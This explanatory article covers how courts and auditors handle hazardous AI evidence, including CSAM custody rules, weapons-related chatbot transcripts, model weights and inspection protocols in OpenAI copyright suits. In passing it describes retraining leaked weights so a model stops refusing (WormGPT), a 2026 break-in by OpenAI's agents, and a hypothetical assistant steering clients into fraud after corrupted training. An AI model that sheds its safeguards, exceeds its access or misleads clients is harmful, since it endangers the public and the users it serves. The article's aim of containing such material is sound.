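# How courts and auditors can examine dangerous AI outputs and model internals without spreading them

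## What makes AI evidence dangerous to examine

Images and text produced by AI systems can be dangerous in themselves, as can a stolen copy of a powerful model. A *hazardous artifact* is an AI output, or part of a model, that can do harm if the wrong person copies, reads or runs it. Courts and regulators increasingly have to examine these artifacts, as do auditors, the outside people or bodies that test a model or check a developer's claims about it. On December 3, 2026, for example, a federal judge in California ordered the release of a mass shooter's conversations with ChatGPT but held back those with guidance on weapons and explosives, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

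Courts have long experience with secret evidence such as trade secrets and medical files. A leak of that material mostly hurts the person it belongs to, and a lawyer can read it without endangering anybody. Dangerous AI outputs and model internals, by contrast, mostly put people outside the case at risk. Lawyers and experts normally start work by copying the evidence, and with this material the copying may itself do the damage.

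### Three kinds of artifact

Possessing an illegal image is itself a crime. In *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg*, Judge Lee (2026) explained that federal law defines child pornography as a visual depiction of a minor engaging in sexually explicit conduct, and that several appeals courts now prefer the term child sexual abuse material (CSAM). A lawyer, expert witness or auditor who saves a copy of such an image risks committing the same offence as the person under investigation.

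Image generators have complicated the rule. The Supreme Court held in 1969 that people may keep obscene material at home, and in 1990 it let states ban even home possession of such images when they show actual children. In August 2026 the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit had to decide how those decisions apply to computer-generated images. It held that the First Amendment protects home possession of AI-generated CSAM that depicts no particular child, according to the advocacy group PACT's *Federal Appeals Court Holds that Home Possession of AI-Generated CSAM is Constitutionally Protected*. Another federal court rejected a similar First Amendment challenge, and a jury convicted the defendant of receiving and possessing such images, according to the Department of Justice's *Repeat Sex Offender Convicted of Child Exploitation Offenses*.

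The Seventh Circuit's exception does little to protect examiners. It covers the home, not law firms or laboratories. It also depends on whether an image is generated or shows a real child, and nobody can reliably tell by looking. Lee wrote that generated images of abuse can be "virtually indistinguishable" from photographs of real children. It is therefore prudent to treat every such file as contraband.

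A weapons-related transcript is different, because holding the text is usually lawful and the danger comes from people reading it. Researchers call this an information hazard, meaning information that may do harm when shared. A paraphrase that keeps the quantities and the order of the steps is about as dangerous as the original, but a sentence saying only that the chatbot explained how to make an explosive reveals none of the method. Examiners need access to the text even to judge how dangerous it is, since the natural test is whether the chatbot told the user more than an ordinary internet search would have.

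The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that researchers who study how much AI helps with weapons development, or who publish their findings, may also inadvertently break national security laws or the treaties banning biological and chemical weapons. Many therefore test models on harmless substitute tasks, such as synthesising a pharmaceutical or growing low-risk bacteria. These tests are safe and legal, but researchers must guess how well the results apply to real weapons.

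The third kind of artifact is a model's *weights*, the numbers it learned in training. A person learns nothing from reading them, but anyone who runs them has the whole model, without the developer's monitoring, filters and account bans, and can train it further so that it stops refusing dangerous requests. The maker of WormGPT, a chatbot that criminals took up in 2023, claimed to have built it by training an openly available model, GPT-J 6B, on data about malicious software. At two bytes per weight, GPT-J's six billion weights take up 12 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick, while a model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes.

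*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) describes the WormGPT case and a leak that is directly relevant to audits. In February 2023, Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers without adequate restrictions. The full model, including its weights, then appeared on BitTorrent, a network whose users share pieces of a file with one another, so there was no central copy for Meta to delete.

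| | Illegal image | Weapons-related transcript | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it does harm | Possession and copying | Reading | Running |
| Typical size | Kilobytes to a few megabytes | Kilobytes; one page may be enough | Gigabytes to terabytes |
| Does a paraphrase carry the same danger? | No; a description is not an image | Yes, if it keeps the technical steps | No; a description will not run, though details of the training can help a rival build a similar model |
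| Can anyone undo a leak? | No; each new copy repeats the offence | No; readers cannot unlearn it | No, once others have downloaded the file |
| Who usually holds the original? | Police or prosecutors after a seizure; before that, the user or an AI company | The AI company, in its logs | The developer |
| Which law applies first? | Criminal law on possession and distribution | Court rules on discovery and secrecy, unless a government has classified the content | Trade secret law and contract |

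Smaller evidence is harder to contain. A guard or a network monitor has some chance of noticing 140 gigabytes leaving a building, but someone can memorize a page of instructions and walk out.

### How courts limit who sees evidence

*Discovery* is the stage of a lawsuit or prosecution when each side obtains evidence from the other. In a civil case, the parties use the court's subpoena power to demand documents, written answers and sworn testimony. According to *Confidential Discovery* (Reagan, 2012), a guide for federal judges, a party is presumptively entitled to everything relevant that its opponent controls, so long as it "knows how to ask for it". This condition is hard to meet against an AI company, because outsiders seldom know which logs, model versions or internal test results exist. Criminal cases have separate and generally narrower discovery rules.

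A *protective order* is a court order limiting who may see evidence and what they may do with it. The side that wants one must show "good cause", meaning that disclosure would cause a specific and serious injury. A general claim of harm is not enough. The order can go as far as "attorneys' eyes only", which lets a lawyer read a document but not show it to the client. Companies often ask for this when a competitor is suing them.

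Such orders rely on the fear of punishment, and they have failed before. In litigation against the drug company Eli Lilly, an expert witness who wanted to publicise confidential documents encouraged a lawyer in a marginally related case to subpoena them from him. He handed them over before the company could object, and the lawyer passed them to the press. Reagan recounts that the courts forbade further distribution and ordered the documents returned, but journalists already had them. The leak of these marketing papers was a scandal, but if they had contained a working recipe for a nerve agent, the order to return them would have come too late to matter.

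*In camera* review means that a judge examines material without the jury or the public present. A judge might read a disputed transcript this way before deciding whether one side must give it to the other. This becomes a problem when the judge hears only one side's explanation of the transcript, because nobody is there to point out what the explanation leaves out.

*Sealing* keeps all or part of a document filed in court out of the public record. The public has no right to see evidence, such as a chat log, that the parties merely exchange in discovery. Once a party files that evidence in support of a motion that could decide the case, the public gains a presumptive right of access to it. Where that right comes from the First Amendment, a judge may seal the evidence only for a compelling reason and must seal as little as possible, according to *Sealing Court Records and Proceedings* (Reagan,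 2010).

### What there is to see inside a model

A language model splits text into words and word fragments, turns each into a list of numbers, and passes those numbers through a series of layers. Each layer combines them with its own weights. The intermediate results, called *activations*, are specific to that text, and the computer soon overwrites them. The last layer produces *logits*, one score for each possible next word or fragment. Software converts the logits into probabilities by the formula p<sub>i</sub> = e<sup>z<sub>i</sub></sup> / Σ<sub>j</sub> e<sup>z<sub>j</sub></sup>, where z<sub>i</sub> is the logit of candidate i. It then chooses one of the candidates. A candidate whose logit is 3 points higher than another's is about 20 times as likely, because e³ is roughly 20.

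*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access, based on how much an outsider can see. With *black-box* access, an examiner can put questions to the model and read its answers. *Grey-box* access adds some of the internals, such as logits or selected activations. *White-box* access covers everything, including the weights, and lets the examiner train the model further.

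Lower levels of access can miss dangerous outputs. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to a certain question once in a hundred tries. An auditor with black-box access who asks a hundred times still has a 37 percent chance (0.99<sup>100</sup>) of never seeing it. Logits would show at once that the model had given some probability to beginning that answer. But Charnock and colleagues note that an evaluator may also be able to use logits to work out a model's size and parts of its design, which developers guard as trade secrets.

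The labels for levels of access are not fully settled. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) uses "grey-box" for the access of a business that runs someone else's model and holds its logs and prompts but none of its internals. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, 2026) puts logs, training data and company documents in a separate class, "outside-the-box" access. A court order or audit contract that specified only "grey-box access" would invite a dispute, so it should list the items to be provided.

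### Who has to examine it, and what they must establish

A plaintiff suing an AI company usually has to prove the case by a preponderance of the evidence, which the U.S. Courts' *Glossary of Legal Terms* defines as "50 percent plus". In practice, the plaintiff needs logs to show the prompt and the system's output, and must also show that the output caused the injury. The company needs the same logs for its defence, perhaps to show that the user worked hard to get around its safeguards.

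In a criminal case the government must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, and the accused must be able to challenge its evidence. After the Seventh Circuit's decision, a possession charge may depend on whether a picture shows a real child, and a defence expert can hardly address that question without examining the file. The judge must decide how much secrecy the case justifies and what the jury may see, and jurors must decide the facts from what they are shown.

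Auditors ask whether a model has a dangerous ability and whether its safeguards work. Their typical error is a false negative, where a test misses a real danger. Regulators want to know whether a developer obeyed the rules and, after an accident, what caused it.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun work through an invented accident in which a financial firm's AI assistant begins steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The model's developer, which has the weights and training data, traces the behaviour to corrupted training examples with high confidence. The firm has only its logs and prompts and reaches a conclusion with medium confidence. The regulator sees little beyond the outputs, and the developer has updated the model by the time the regulator starts work. The regulator can show that the assistant behaved badly, but not whether the fault lay in the model or in the inputs people gave it.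 The method has not been tested in a run of real investigations, but the example shows a plausible and uncomfortable pattern in which the company with the best evidence has a stake in the answer.

Litigants can ask a judge to compel that company to give them access, but auditors usually cannot. Outside access to the leading models still depends on the developer's discretion and is often limited to black-box access, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*.

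### Containment against scrutiny

Every restriction described so far reduces the number of people who could spread a hazardous artifact, but also makes the evidence harder to scrutinize. A lawyer under an attorneys'-eyes-only order cannot ask the client whether a transcript looks complete. Jurors who get a summary have to trust whoever wrote it. Black-box access protects the weights, but it also makes rare behaviour easier to miss. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) points out that the three outsiders who investigated a 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents could not query the main model involved. Sealing evidence keeps a recipe out of the newspapers, but also prevents the public from judging whether the company was careless or the court too lenient.

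A company that asks for secrecy in the name of public safety may also be protecting a trade secret or avoiding embarrassment. The same redaction serves all three purposes, so an outsider cannot tell why the company wants it without seeing the redacted material.

But limiting the spread of evidence can sometimes allow more scrutiny. Parties hand over more material, and resist less, when they know it will stay confidential. Reagan writes that protective orders "grease the wheels of discovery". Charnock and colleagues argue similarly that controlled channels and ordinary security measures could let developers give auditors more access to a model than they do now. How much access an examiner needs also depends on what they have to prove. A plaintiff who only has to prove that a chatbot gave advice on explosives may accept a signed admission that it did. One who claims that the company trained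 the model carelessly will need the training records, and probably an expert with access to the model itself.

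## Writing the protective order and setting up the inspection room

Federal judges issue protective orders in civil cases under Rule 26(c) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. The rule lets them protect "a party or person" from annoyance, embarrassment, oppression, or undue burden or expense. A judge may forbid a disclosure, set its time and place, decide who attends, or require the parties to reveal a trade secret only in a particular way. A party must try to resolve the dispute over disclosure with its opponent before asking for an order. In large cases, the two sides usually draft the order together and give it to the judge to sign. The company producing the documents then decides which ones to stamp confidential, and a judge normally reviews a stamp only if the other side challenges it.

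### The order in the authors' cases

John Grisham, George R.R. Martin and other writers are suing OpenAI and Microsoft in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, alleging that the companies used their books without permission to train the models behind ChatGPT. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang signed a protective order in their cases in March 2025. The court's *Proposed Modified Stipulated Protective Order* (2025) sorts sensitive evidence into three tiers.

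| Tier | What qualifies | Who on the other side may see it |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential | Anything that Rule 26(c) protects | Outside lawyers, experts, and the employees and in-house lawyers who need it for the case |
| Highly Confidential – Attorneys' Eyes Only | Extremely sensitive material whose disclosure risks serious harm that milder measures could not avoid | Outside lawyers, designated in-house lawyers, experts |
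| Highly Confidential – Source Code | Computer code and detailed technical designs that carry the same risk | Outside lawyers and up to three outside experts |

Despite the middle tier's name, court staff, court reporters, jury consultants and outside vendors may also see "attorneys' eyes only" documents, as may anyone who wrote or received them. Most of these people must first sign a non-disclosure agreement, but a document can still reach many people without anyone breaking the order.

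Before lawyers show their own expert anything from the upper two tiers, they must investigate and sign a declaration that the expert has never worked for the producing company, or worked or consulted for a direct competitor. The order defines a direct competitor as any company that develops AI models, tools or services to sell or offer to the public, which rules out a large share of the people who know how these systems work. If an expert fails this test, the lawyers can give the producing company the expert's name and the reason for the failure. The company then has ten days to ask the judge to stop the lawyers from showing the expert the material. An expert who passes can stay anonymous unless they come to inspect source code, in which case the company must receive their name.

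This vetting checks the expert for commercial conflicts of interest. It does not require anyone to ask whether the expert has handled dangerous material before, or to run a background check like those done for security clearances.

Source code gets the strictest handling. Experts read it on a computer with no network connection and may request printouts of no more than 50 consecutive pages. They must keep the printouts in a locked area. If the pages have to be moved, they are carried by hand or sent by Federal Express or a similarly reliable courier.

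Within 60 days after the case and all appeals end, each recipient must return or destroy the protected material and certify in writing that it has done so. But lawyers may keep archival copies of court filings, exhibits, expert reports and their own working papers, even where these contain protected material. They must keep that material secret indefinitely, but they may also keep the copies indefinitely. This hardly matters for a pricing strategy, which goes stale, but instructions for making a toxin would stay dangerous in a law firm's archive for decades.

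These terms can change during a case. In July, Wang (2025) directed the parties in *Authors Guild v. OpenAI Inc* to file a revised protective order if they could settle a dispute over it, so the March version may not be final.

### Inside the inspection room

The order left training data to a separate protocol, which the parties were still negotiating. The template for such protocols came from *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a California lawsuit also brought by authors, including the novelist Paul Tremblay and the comedian Sarah Silverman. Law360's *Order Lays Out Security Details For ChatGPT Discovery* (2024) reported that a magistrate judge in that case adopted terms the two sides had agreed on. According to Futurism, this was the first time OpenAI had let outsiders see its training data. The law firm Sterne Kessler dates the protocol to September 24, 2024, and notes that litigants in other cases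 have since borrowed from it.

The inspectors in *Tremblay v. OpenAI* examined training data at OpenAI's San Francisco office, on a secured computer without internet or network access. They had to show identification and sign a visitors' log and a non-disclosure agreement. They could take notes by hand or on a computer that OpenAI provided, but could not copy training data into their notes, according to Advanced Television's *OpenAI has to open training data* (2024).

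Ten days later Wang approved a closely related protocol for the newspapers suing OpenAI in New York. *Stipulation and Order re Training Data Inspection Protocol* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2024) shows how such a visit works.

The newspapers' lawyers give OpenAI five days' notice of an inspection and name each new reviewer at least five business days before that person's first session. If the experts want to use their own software, they must supply a licensed copy a week ahead, at their own expense, for OpenAI to approve and install. On the day, they show government photo identification, sign in, and leave phones, cameras and drives outside. The room has a laptop that connects to the computer holding the training data but not to any unauthorized machine. A guide file lists the available data and includes instructions for searching it.

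OpenAI may watch the inspectors, but only from outside the room and only to check that nobody is copying data. It must provide a nearby room, with internet access and no monitoring, where they can talk. The inspectors take notes on a second computer. The notes may include statistics, such as how often a search term appeared, and may identify particular files. The inspectors may not encrypt or encode the notes. At the end of the day, they copy their notes onto a drive while OpenAI supervises.

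To take away any of the data itself, an inspector saves a limited excerpt in a folder called "Print Request", with its file name and location. OpenAI then has seven business days to release the excerpt or object. If it objects, the sides have three more business days to confer before the newspapers can go to the judge. A disputed excerpt can therefore take two weeks to reach the judge, plus the time needed for a ruling. OpenAI also learns from the requests which passages interest its opponents.

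The ban on copying suits a database whose value lies in its exact contents. It would do much less to contain a weapons recipe, because an inspector could obey the ban and still write down the method in their own words. OpenAI's process does have a person review print requests before material leaves the room, but the listed grounds for objecting are that a request is excessive, unjustified or made for the wrong purpose, and they don't include the danger of the content.

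Other developers have adopted similar rooms. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a suit by authors against the maker of Claude, the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order re Inspection Data Protocol* (2025) provided for a secure room and a computer without external internet access.

### When the room is too small for the data

Lawyers adapted these protocols from source code protocols, but training data is far larger. Sterne Kessler compares the roughly 100 million lines of code in Facebook's app with the 15 trillion tokens, or word fragments, on which Meta trained its Llama 3 model. The Tremblay plaintiffs had to abandon a search of one dataset for a single book because it would have taken more than six hours.

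The plaintiffs then asked for the data itself. OpenAI offered only the documents of 20,000 words or more from a dataset called English Colang, arguing that handing over the rest would be burdensome and would expose the data on a less secure system. On January 27, 2025, four months after the inspection protocol, the court ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs' lawyers the complete dataset, as Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025) recounts. In response to the security concern, the judge ordered an updated security protocol, filed under seal, and kept the dataset's size secret.

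That was a reasonable result for a copyright case. It also shows that material will stay in a secure room only as long as the examiner can do the work there, so a court that wants to contain hazardous material will have to insist on enough computing power and good search tools.

A company can avoid handing over data by computing a *hash*, a short digital fingerprint, of every work in the dataset. The plaintiffs hash their own books and look for matches, so neither side needs to read the other's files. Sterne Kessler recommends this shortcut to defendants. Hash matching can establish whether the dataset contains an exact copy of a known file, but not whether a chatbot gave somebody dangerous advice in new wording. In a suit by record companies against Udio, an AI music service, the plaintiffs examined the training audio with commercial software that recognizes recordings.

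### Whether any order covers model weights

None of these orders sets terms for inspecting a model's weights. The New York inspection protocol covers data used to train OpenAI's language models. The source-code tier in the authors' lawsuits covers code, formulas, specifications and schematics that define or describe the structure of software, but does not list weights. A lawyer could argue that weights are learned numbers in a formula that defines how the model works. An opponent could answer that weights are neither code nor a description of anything, since nobody can read them.

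The phrase "model weights" appears in a 2026 order in litigation over ByHeart infant formula, but that order aims to keep evidence out of the weights of AI tools. Another court may have addressed inspection of model weights in a sealed document, as the Tremblay court did with its security protocol, so the public record cannot settle whether any court has done so.

Treating weights as source code would work badly. The paper's protective order requires the computer for reading code to match the ones the company ordinarily uses to work with code, which may be far too weak to run a large model. An expert could then look at the weights but not query the model. Fifty printed pages, at 500 numbers a page, would hold only 25,000 of the model's billions of weights. A useful order would have to let the expert run the model on suitable hardware, specify which internals the expert may record, and limit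 how much data leaves the room.

### Twenty million conversations

The largest dispute so far has been over chat logs. The newspapers wanted to know how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles, and OpenAI held tens of billions of conversations. OpenAI has to decompress old conversations before it can search their text, so the sides argued over how many to sample. The newspapers first proposed more than 1.4 billion and later asked the court for 120 million. The sides agreed, at least for now, on OpenAI's figure of 20 million, which is at most 0.2 percent of the total.

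In October 2025 the two sides disagreed about how much of the sample OpenAI had to hand over. In its objection to the court's later orders, OpenAI (2025) described an offer to find the relevant conversations by searching for keywords and for strings of words that matched the newspapers' articles. Software classifiers would sort the remaining conversations by type, so that both sides could study how people use ChatGPT without reading those conversations. The newspapers and their expert had estimated that 0.001 to 0.006 percent of conversations were relevant in this narrow sense, or 200 to 1,200 in a sample of 20 million.

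On November 7, Wang (2025) ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million records in *In re OpenAI, Inc.* She wrote that OpenAI had not explained why the protective order and its own removal of identifying details did not adequately protect users. She also cited a case in which music publishers were to receive a full sample of 5 million records from Anthropic. In a letter a week later, OpenAI (2025) objected that Anthropic had volunteered that sample, and that no court would make Google hand over millions of irrelevant Gmail messages, even under a protective order.

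District Judge Sidney Stein upheld Wang's orders on January 5, 2026. The judges refused OpenAI's selection mainly because conversations with no trace of a newspaper article were still relevant. OpenAI's fair use defence depends partly on the claim that people mostly use ChatGPT for other things, and the newspapers were entitled to test that claim. Stein also found no authority requiring a judge to choose the least burdensome form of discovery, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). The article adds that when one side runs the search, the other cannot check whether the results are complete or test a different theory.

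Stein relied on three safeguards for users' privacy: the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the removal of identifying details, and the existing protective order. He wrote that Wang had "adequately balanced" privacy against relevance, as quoted in ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*.

OpenAI had challenged all three safeguards: the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and the protective order. A smaller sample does not protect the people still in it. Removing names and contact details leaves everything else people typed, such as medical histories or trading strategies, and sometimes that text is enough to identify them. In 2006 the internet company AOL published the search queries of 650,000 users without their names, and two *New York Times* reporters identified one of them. OpenAI cited *SEC v. Rajaratnam*,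 a 2010 appeal over thousands of wiretapped calls, against the protective order. The court in that case held that such an order was insufficient because it would not stop the first disclosure to the other parties. Pearl Cohen's *OpenAI Must Produce Millions of User Conversation Logs in Discovery* reports that Stein distinguished the case because ChatGPT's users had "voluntarily disclosed" their conversations to OpenAI, whereas the government had recorded the calls in secret.

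OpenAI's criticism of the safeguards was largely sound, but that does not mean the judges should have let the company choose the evidence. The newspapers had reason to distrust a search run by their opponent. Handing over 20 million private conversations to remove that doubt, however, is a serious loss of privacy.

The safeguards would be even less effective at containing dangerous text. Removing the user's name from a conversation about nerve agents does not remove the chemistry. If one conversation in a million contained usable instructions for a weapon, a sample of 20 million would include about 20 of them, and the lawyers would not know which ones until somebody read them. OpenAI's classifiers might have been able to flag such conversations before the handover. But the dispute was about copyright and privacy, and the judges did not address weapons in their recorded reasons.

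On March 9, 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million conversations, from before the company installed a filter to stop ChatGPT repeating copyrighted books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). She put off ruling on the plaintiffs' request to punish OpenAI. *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) describes these logs as recently discovered and reports that the parties were to discuss privacy protections at a confidential settlement conference. The two orders together cover 108 million conversations, close to the 120 million the newspapers originally requested.

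### Feeding the evidence to a chatbot

Lawyers increasingly use AI to read what the other side produces, which creates a new route for leaks. Pasting a confidential document into a chatbot sends it to the chatbot's provider, which may store it, let staff review it or train a later model on it. In 2026, several courts wrote limits on this use of AI into their protective orders.

In *Morgan v. V2X, Inc*, a Colorado employment case, a man representing himself used an AI tool to prepare his case and refused to name it. His former employer wanted to know whether the tool had exposed the company's confidential documents. In her March 30 order, Braswell (2026) accepted that the law protects a self-represented person's preparatory work with AI, but required him to name the tool because he had not shown how doing so would reveal his strategy.

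Braswell also rewrote the protective order. Nobody may now enter confidential information into an AI tool unless the provider's contract forbids it to store the inputs, use them for training or disclose them to third parties, and lets the user delete them on demand. The law firm Fredrikson contrasts this with *Fiorito*, in which the court banned all use of generative AI with confidential information. Braswell's version is more useful to somebody who cannot afford a legal team, though it still rules out the standard versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

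According to HaystackID's *A New eDiscovery Frontier*, the ByHeart order of April 23 similarly bars uploading protected material to an AI application that would train on it or otherwise include it in model weights, and requires controls for deleting the material and blocking access to it.

The court in *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals* went further. Residents near a Kansas chemical plant were suing over emissions that they said had made them ill, and an existing order already kept confidential documents out of public AI tools. On March 25 the court extended that limit to everything produced in discovery, confidential or not. According to *Court Extends Protective Order's AI Restrictions to All Discovery Materials* (Boehning and Toal, 2026), the residents argued that this would raise their costs, restrict their free speech and guard against a speculative harm. The court replied that both sides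 could still use private AI tools, and that the residents had never really answered the point that nobody can retrieve material from a public tool. It also reasoned that companies would produce less and redact more if they expected opponents to upload whole productions to public chatbots.

A chatbot's weights do not normally change while it processes a document, so the court was imprecise in treating public AI tools as continually learning from what people upload. The risk is that the provider keeps the text and uses it in a later round of training. Deleting the stored copy would then not remove what the new model learned, so the court's conclusion still holds for providers that train on their users' data.

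Berman (2026), who runs an e-discovery firm, argues that clauses like these are becoming a "standard of care" for lawyers. A lawyer with a weapons transcript would be wise to want one. But the clauses regulate what a provider does with its inputs and don't cover what the model outputs. Someone could give a transcript with the key steps blacked out to a private AI tool that complies with every clause, and ask it to suggest what was missing. An order covering hazardous text should forbid that as well.

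### How the arrangements have gone wrong

The New York inspection had technical problems within weeks. OpenAI had given the newspapers two virtual machines (computers simulated in software) for searching its training data. In a November 2024 letter to the court, the newspapers' lawyers wrote that OpenAI engineers had erased the programs and search results stored on one of them. The newspapers' team had spent more than 150 hours on the searches that month. OpenAI recovered much of the data, but without the original folder structure and file names, so the newspapers could no longer use it to trace where their articles had gone into the models. Their lawyers said they had no reason to think the erasure was deliberate. OpenAI replied that the newspapers had requested the settings change that caused the problem, and that there was no reason to think any files had been lost.

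Whoever was to blame, the inspectors' work was vulnerable because it was stored on the opponent's equipment, and they could not keep a backup elsewhere of results that contained training data. An order that confines evidence to one place should also require protected backups there and forbid the host to change the machines without the inspectors' written consent.

Leaks also happen through carelessness. In the patent litigation between Apple and Samsung, Samsung's law firm, Quinn Emanuel, prepared an expert report containing the terms of Apple's patent licences with Nokia and other companies. Only outside lawyers were allowed to see those terms, but in 2012 a junior lawyer failed to black out all of them. The firm then put the report on a server and sent instructions for opening it to more than 50 Samsung employees. Apple and Nokia found out over a year later, after a Samsung executive told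 Nokia that he knew its terms. The court ordered the law firm to pay the two companies' legal costs, about $2 million, but the executives still knew what was in the licences.

Restrictions can also be so tight that the inspection is useless. In *State v. Pickett*, a murder case that a New Jersey appeals court decided in February 2021, prosecutors relied on TrueAllele, a program that estimates how likely it is that a suspect's DNA is part of a mixed sample. The defence wanted to examine the source code for errors. The program's maker, Cybergenetics, offered to let the defence's experts read the code on a computer the company controlled. The experts could take only handwritten notes, and would be automatically liable for $1 million if the material leaked.

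The program had about 170,000 lines of code. The company's founder, Mark Perlin, argued that reading it at ten lines an hour would take eight and a half years, which is correct for someone working 2,000 hours a year. But he assumed that an expert would read every line in order, whereas software testers normally search the code, run it and concentrate on the parts most likely to fail. His estimate reflects the terms on offer more than the work that source-code review requires. The defence's experts argued that nobody could test the program properly under those terms, and few independent experts would risk $1 million over an accident.

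The appeals court ordered access to the code and to related records, such as bug reports and change logs, under a suitable protective order. It held that a defendant who shows a specific need for such material may examine it when the prosecution relies on novel software of this kind. Pickett was a criminal case, where the accused's liberty is at stake, so a company in a civil suit would resist applying the ruling there. Even in a civil case, though, a judge who receives proposed inspection terms should ask an expert whether anybody could do the inspection under them.

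### What these orders lack for dangerous material

The orders are worded to protect trade secrets and privacy. Under the authors' order, a company may stamp material if the law restricts its disclosure, or if disclosure would harm the business, commercial, financial or personal interests of the company or of a third party to whom somebody owes a duty of confidentiality. Nobody owes such a duty to the people whom a home-made weapon might kill. A company could probably still stamp a dangerous transcript by pointing to its own reputation, but any protection for the public would be incidental, and the company could withdraw the stamp whenever it wanted.

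Judges can fix this by adding "serious danger to public safety" to an order's grounds for restricting a document. *Jeffries* lends support, because the court treated the defendants' membership of the chemical sector, which the government considers critical infrastructure, as a reason for tighter limits. If the risk of exposing a chemical plant's documents can help to establish good cause, the risk of spreading a method for making explosives should too.

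Finding the dangerous items in the first place is harder. The orders assume that the producing company knows which documents are sensitive and can stamp them before handing them over, but nobody knows which of millions of chat logs are sensitive. The OpenAI logs went through a process designed only to remove identifying details. That process had taken two and a half months by October 30, 2025, according to the newspapers, and OpenAI was still working on it in December. Screening for weapons content would add to the delay, and it would miss some dangerous logs and flag some harmless ones.

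The other weak point of these protective orders is their penalties. Someone who discloses protected material by mistake must tell the company, try to get the copies back and ask the recipients to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Someone who does it deliberately risks punishment for contempt of court. Lawyers fear this because it can ruin a career, and most confidential evidence never leaks. But the threat works best on people who want to keep practising law, and it does little to stop a thief who breaks into an expert's laptop. If licence terms leak, a court can order compensation for the owner, but strangers harmed by a leaked recipe would be much harder to compensate, or even to identify.

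A court dealing with hazardous artifacts therefore needs someone to look for them before the handover. If the company did this, the plaintiffs would have to trust their opponent to withhold only what is dangerous, so a neutral screener is preferable. Rule 53 of the same federal rules lets judges appoint an outside expert, called a special master, to do work the court cannot do effectively itself, and the parties normally pay for it.

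## Keeping illegal images in official custody while both sides examine them

Rule 16 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure normally lets a defendant inspect and copy the items that prosecutors plan to use at trial. In 2006, Congress made an exception for CSAM, which federal statutes still call child pornography. Under that law, the Adam Walsh Act, the government or the court keeps the images, and the defence has to examine them where they are held.

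### How the custody rule works

The exception is 18 U.S.C. § 3509(m), which requires anything that meets the federal definition of child pornography to stay in the "care, custody, and control" of the government or the court. The judge must refuse a defendant's request for a copy so long as the government makes the material "reasonably available". The government meets that condition by giving the defendant, the defence lawyer and any expert the defence may want to call at trial "ample opportunity for inspection, viewing, and examination" at a government facility. If that opportunity is inadequate, the judge can order a copy.

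In 2018 Congress also gave victims a right of access. A person shown in the images can examine them at a government facility or court, along with a lawyer and an expert. But victims can never get a copy, even if the facility is inadequate.

Congress did not define "ample opportunity", so judges have had to work out what the government must provide.

### What counts as ample opportunity

On July 26, 2006, prosecutors in Virginia agreed to give David Knellinger's lawyers a copy of his hard drive. The Adam Walsh Act became law the next day, and the prosecutors withdrew the offer and proposed that the lawyers examine the drive in a private room at the FBI's Richmond office instead. The defence objected, and the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia addressed the objection in *United States v. Knellinger* (2007).

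Knellinger's lawyers wanted to test whether the pictures showed real children or computer-generated ones. Tom Owen, a digital video expert, testified that he would charge about $135,000 to do the analysis in his own laboratory and about $540,000 in a government facility. The higher price did not include the cost of moving his equipment, which was worth about $350,000 and would take three men a week to transport. He doubted the equipment would work reliably after the move and said he would turn the job down. A second video expert said the same. But a third defence expert, who analysed computer records and did not need to look at the pictures, had already examined the drive.

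The prosecutors called no witnesses. They said the analysis was possible in theory at a government facility, and called the virtual-child argument a "fairy tale" because none of the technical experts knew of a case involving wholly virtual children. Judge Robert Payne accepted the experts' unchallenged testimony and ordered a copy for the defence, under a protective order and for use by only one of the two video experts. His refusal to rule out a defence merely because it was new looks wise now that image generators have made images of wholly virtual children common.

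Later that year, a magistrate judge in California reached the opposite result. In *United States v. Flinn*, Hollows (2007) refused to let the defence take a copy of Jeremy Flinn's drives. Flinn's expert, Jeff Fischbach, wanted to build a timeline of who had used the computer and when, not to find out whether the images were real. He wanted to run his own software in his home office, perhaps for days at a stretch.

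This time the government gave evidence about its facility, at a former air force base in Sacramento. An FBI agent described the computers and the two forensic programs installed on them, and said the defence could use the room outside working hours on request. Fischbach conceded that the hardware was good enough and the software was standard in his field. He had also recently examined a computer at a government facility in a national security case, without apparent difficulty.

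Hollows thought that following *Knellinger* would lead to "indirect repeal" of the statute, since an expert could make the same complaints in any case. He required the government to supply reasonably up-to-date tools and let experts bring their own, but not to pay for the defence's preferred way of working. Flinn had not shown that his costs would rise as steeply as Knellinger's, or that no other suitable expert would use the facility. Hollows allowed him to return to court if he tried the facility and had a specific problem.

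Much of the dispute was about the privacy of the defence's work. The FBI agent first testified that an agent would have to be in the room, then withdrew the requirement. Hollows ordered a private space with no direct surveillance. Fischbach could take away any electronic information he needed, except child pornography, if he certified in writing that he had taken none. The government could inspect what he took only if he failed to certify this. An earlier compromise, in which the government would delete the images and hand over the rest of the drive, had collapsed because the government could not guarantee that it had found every image.

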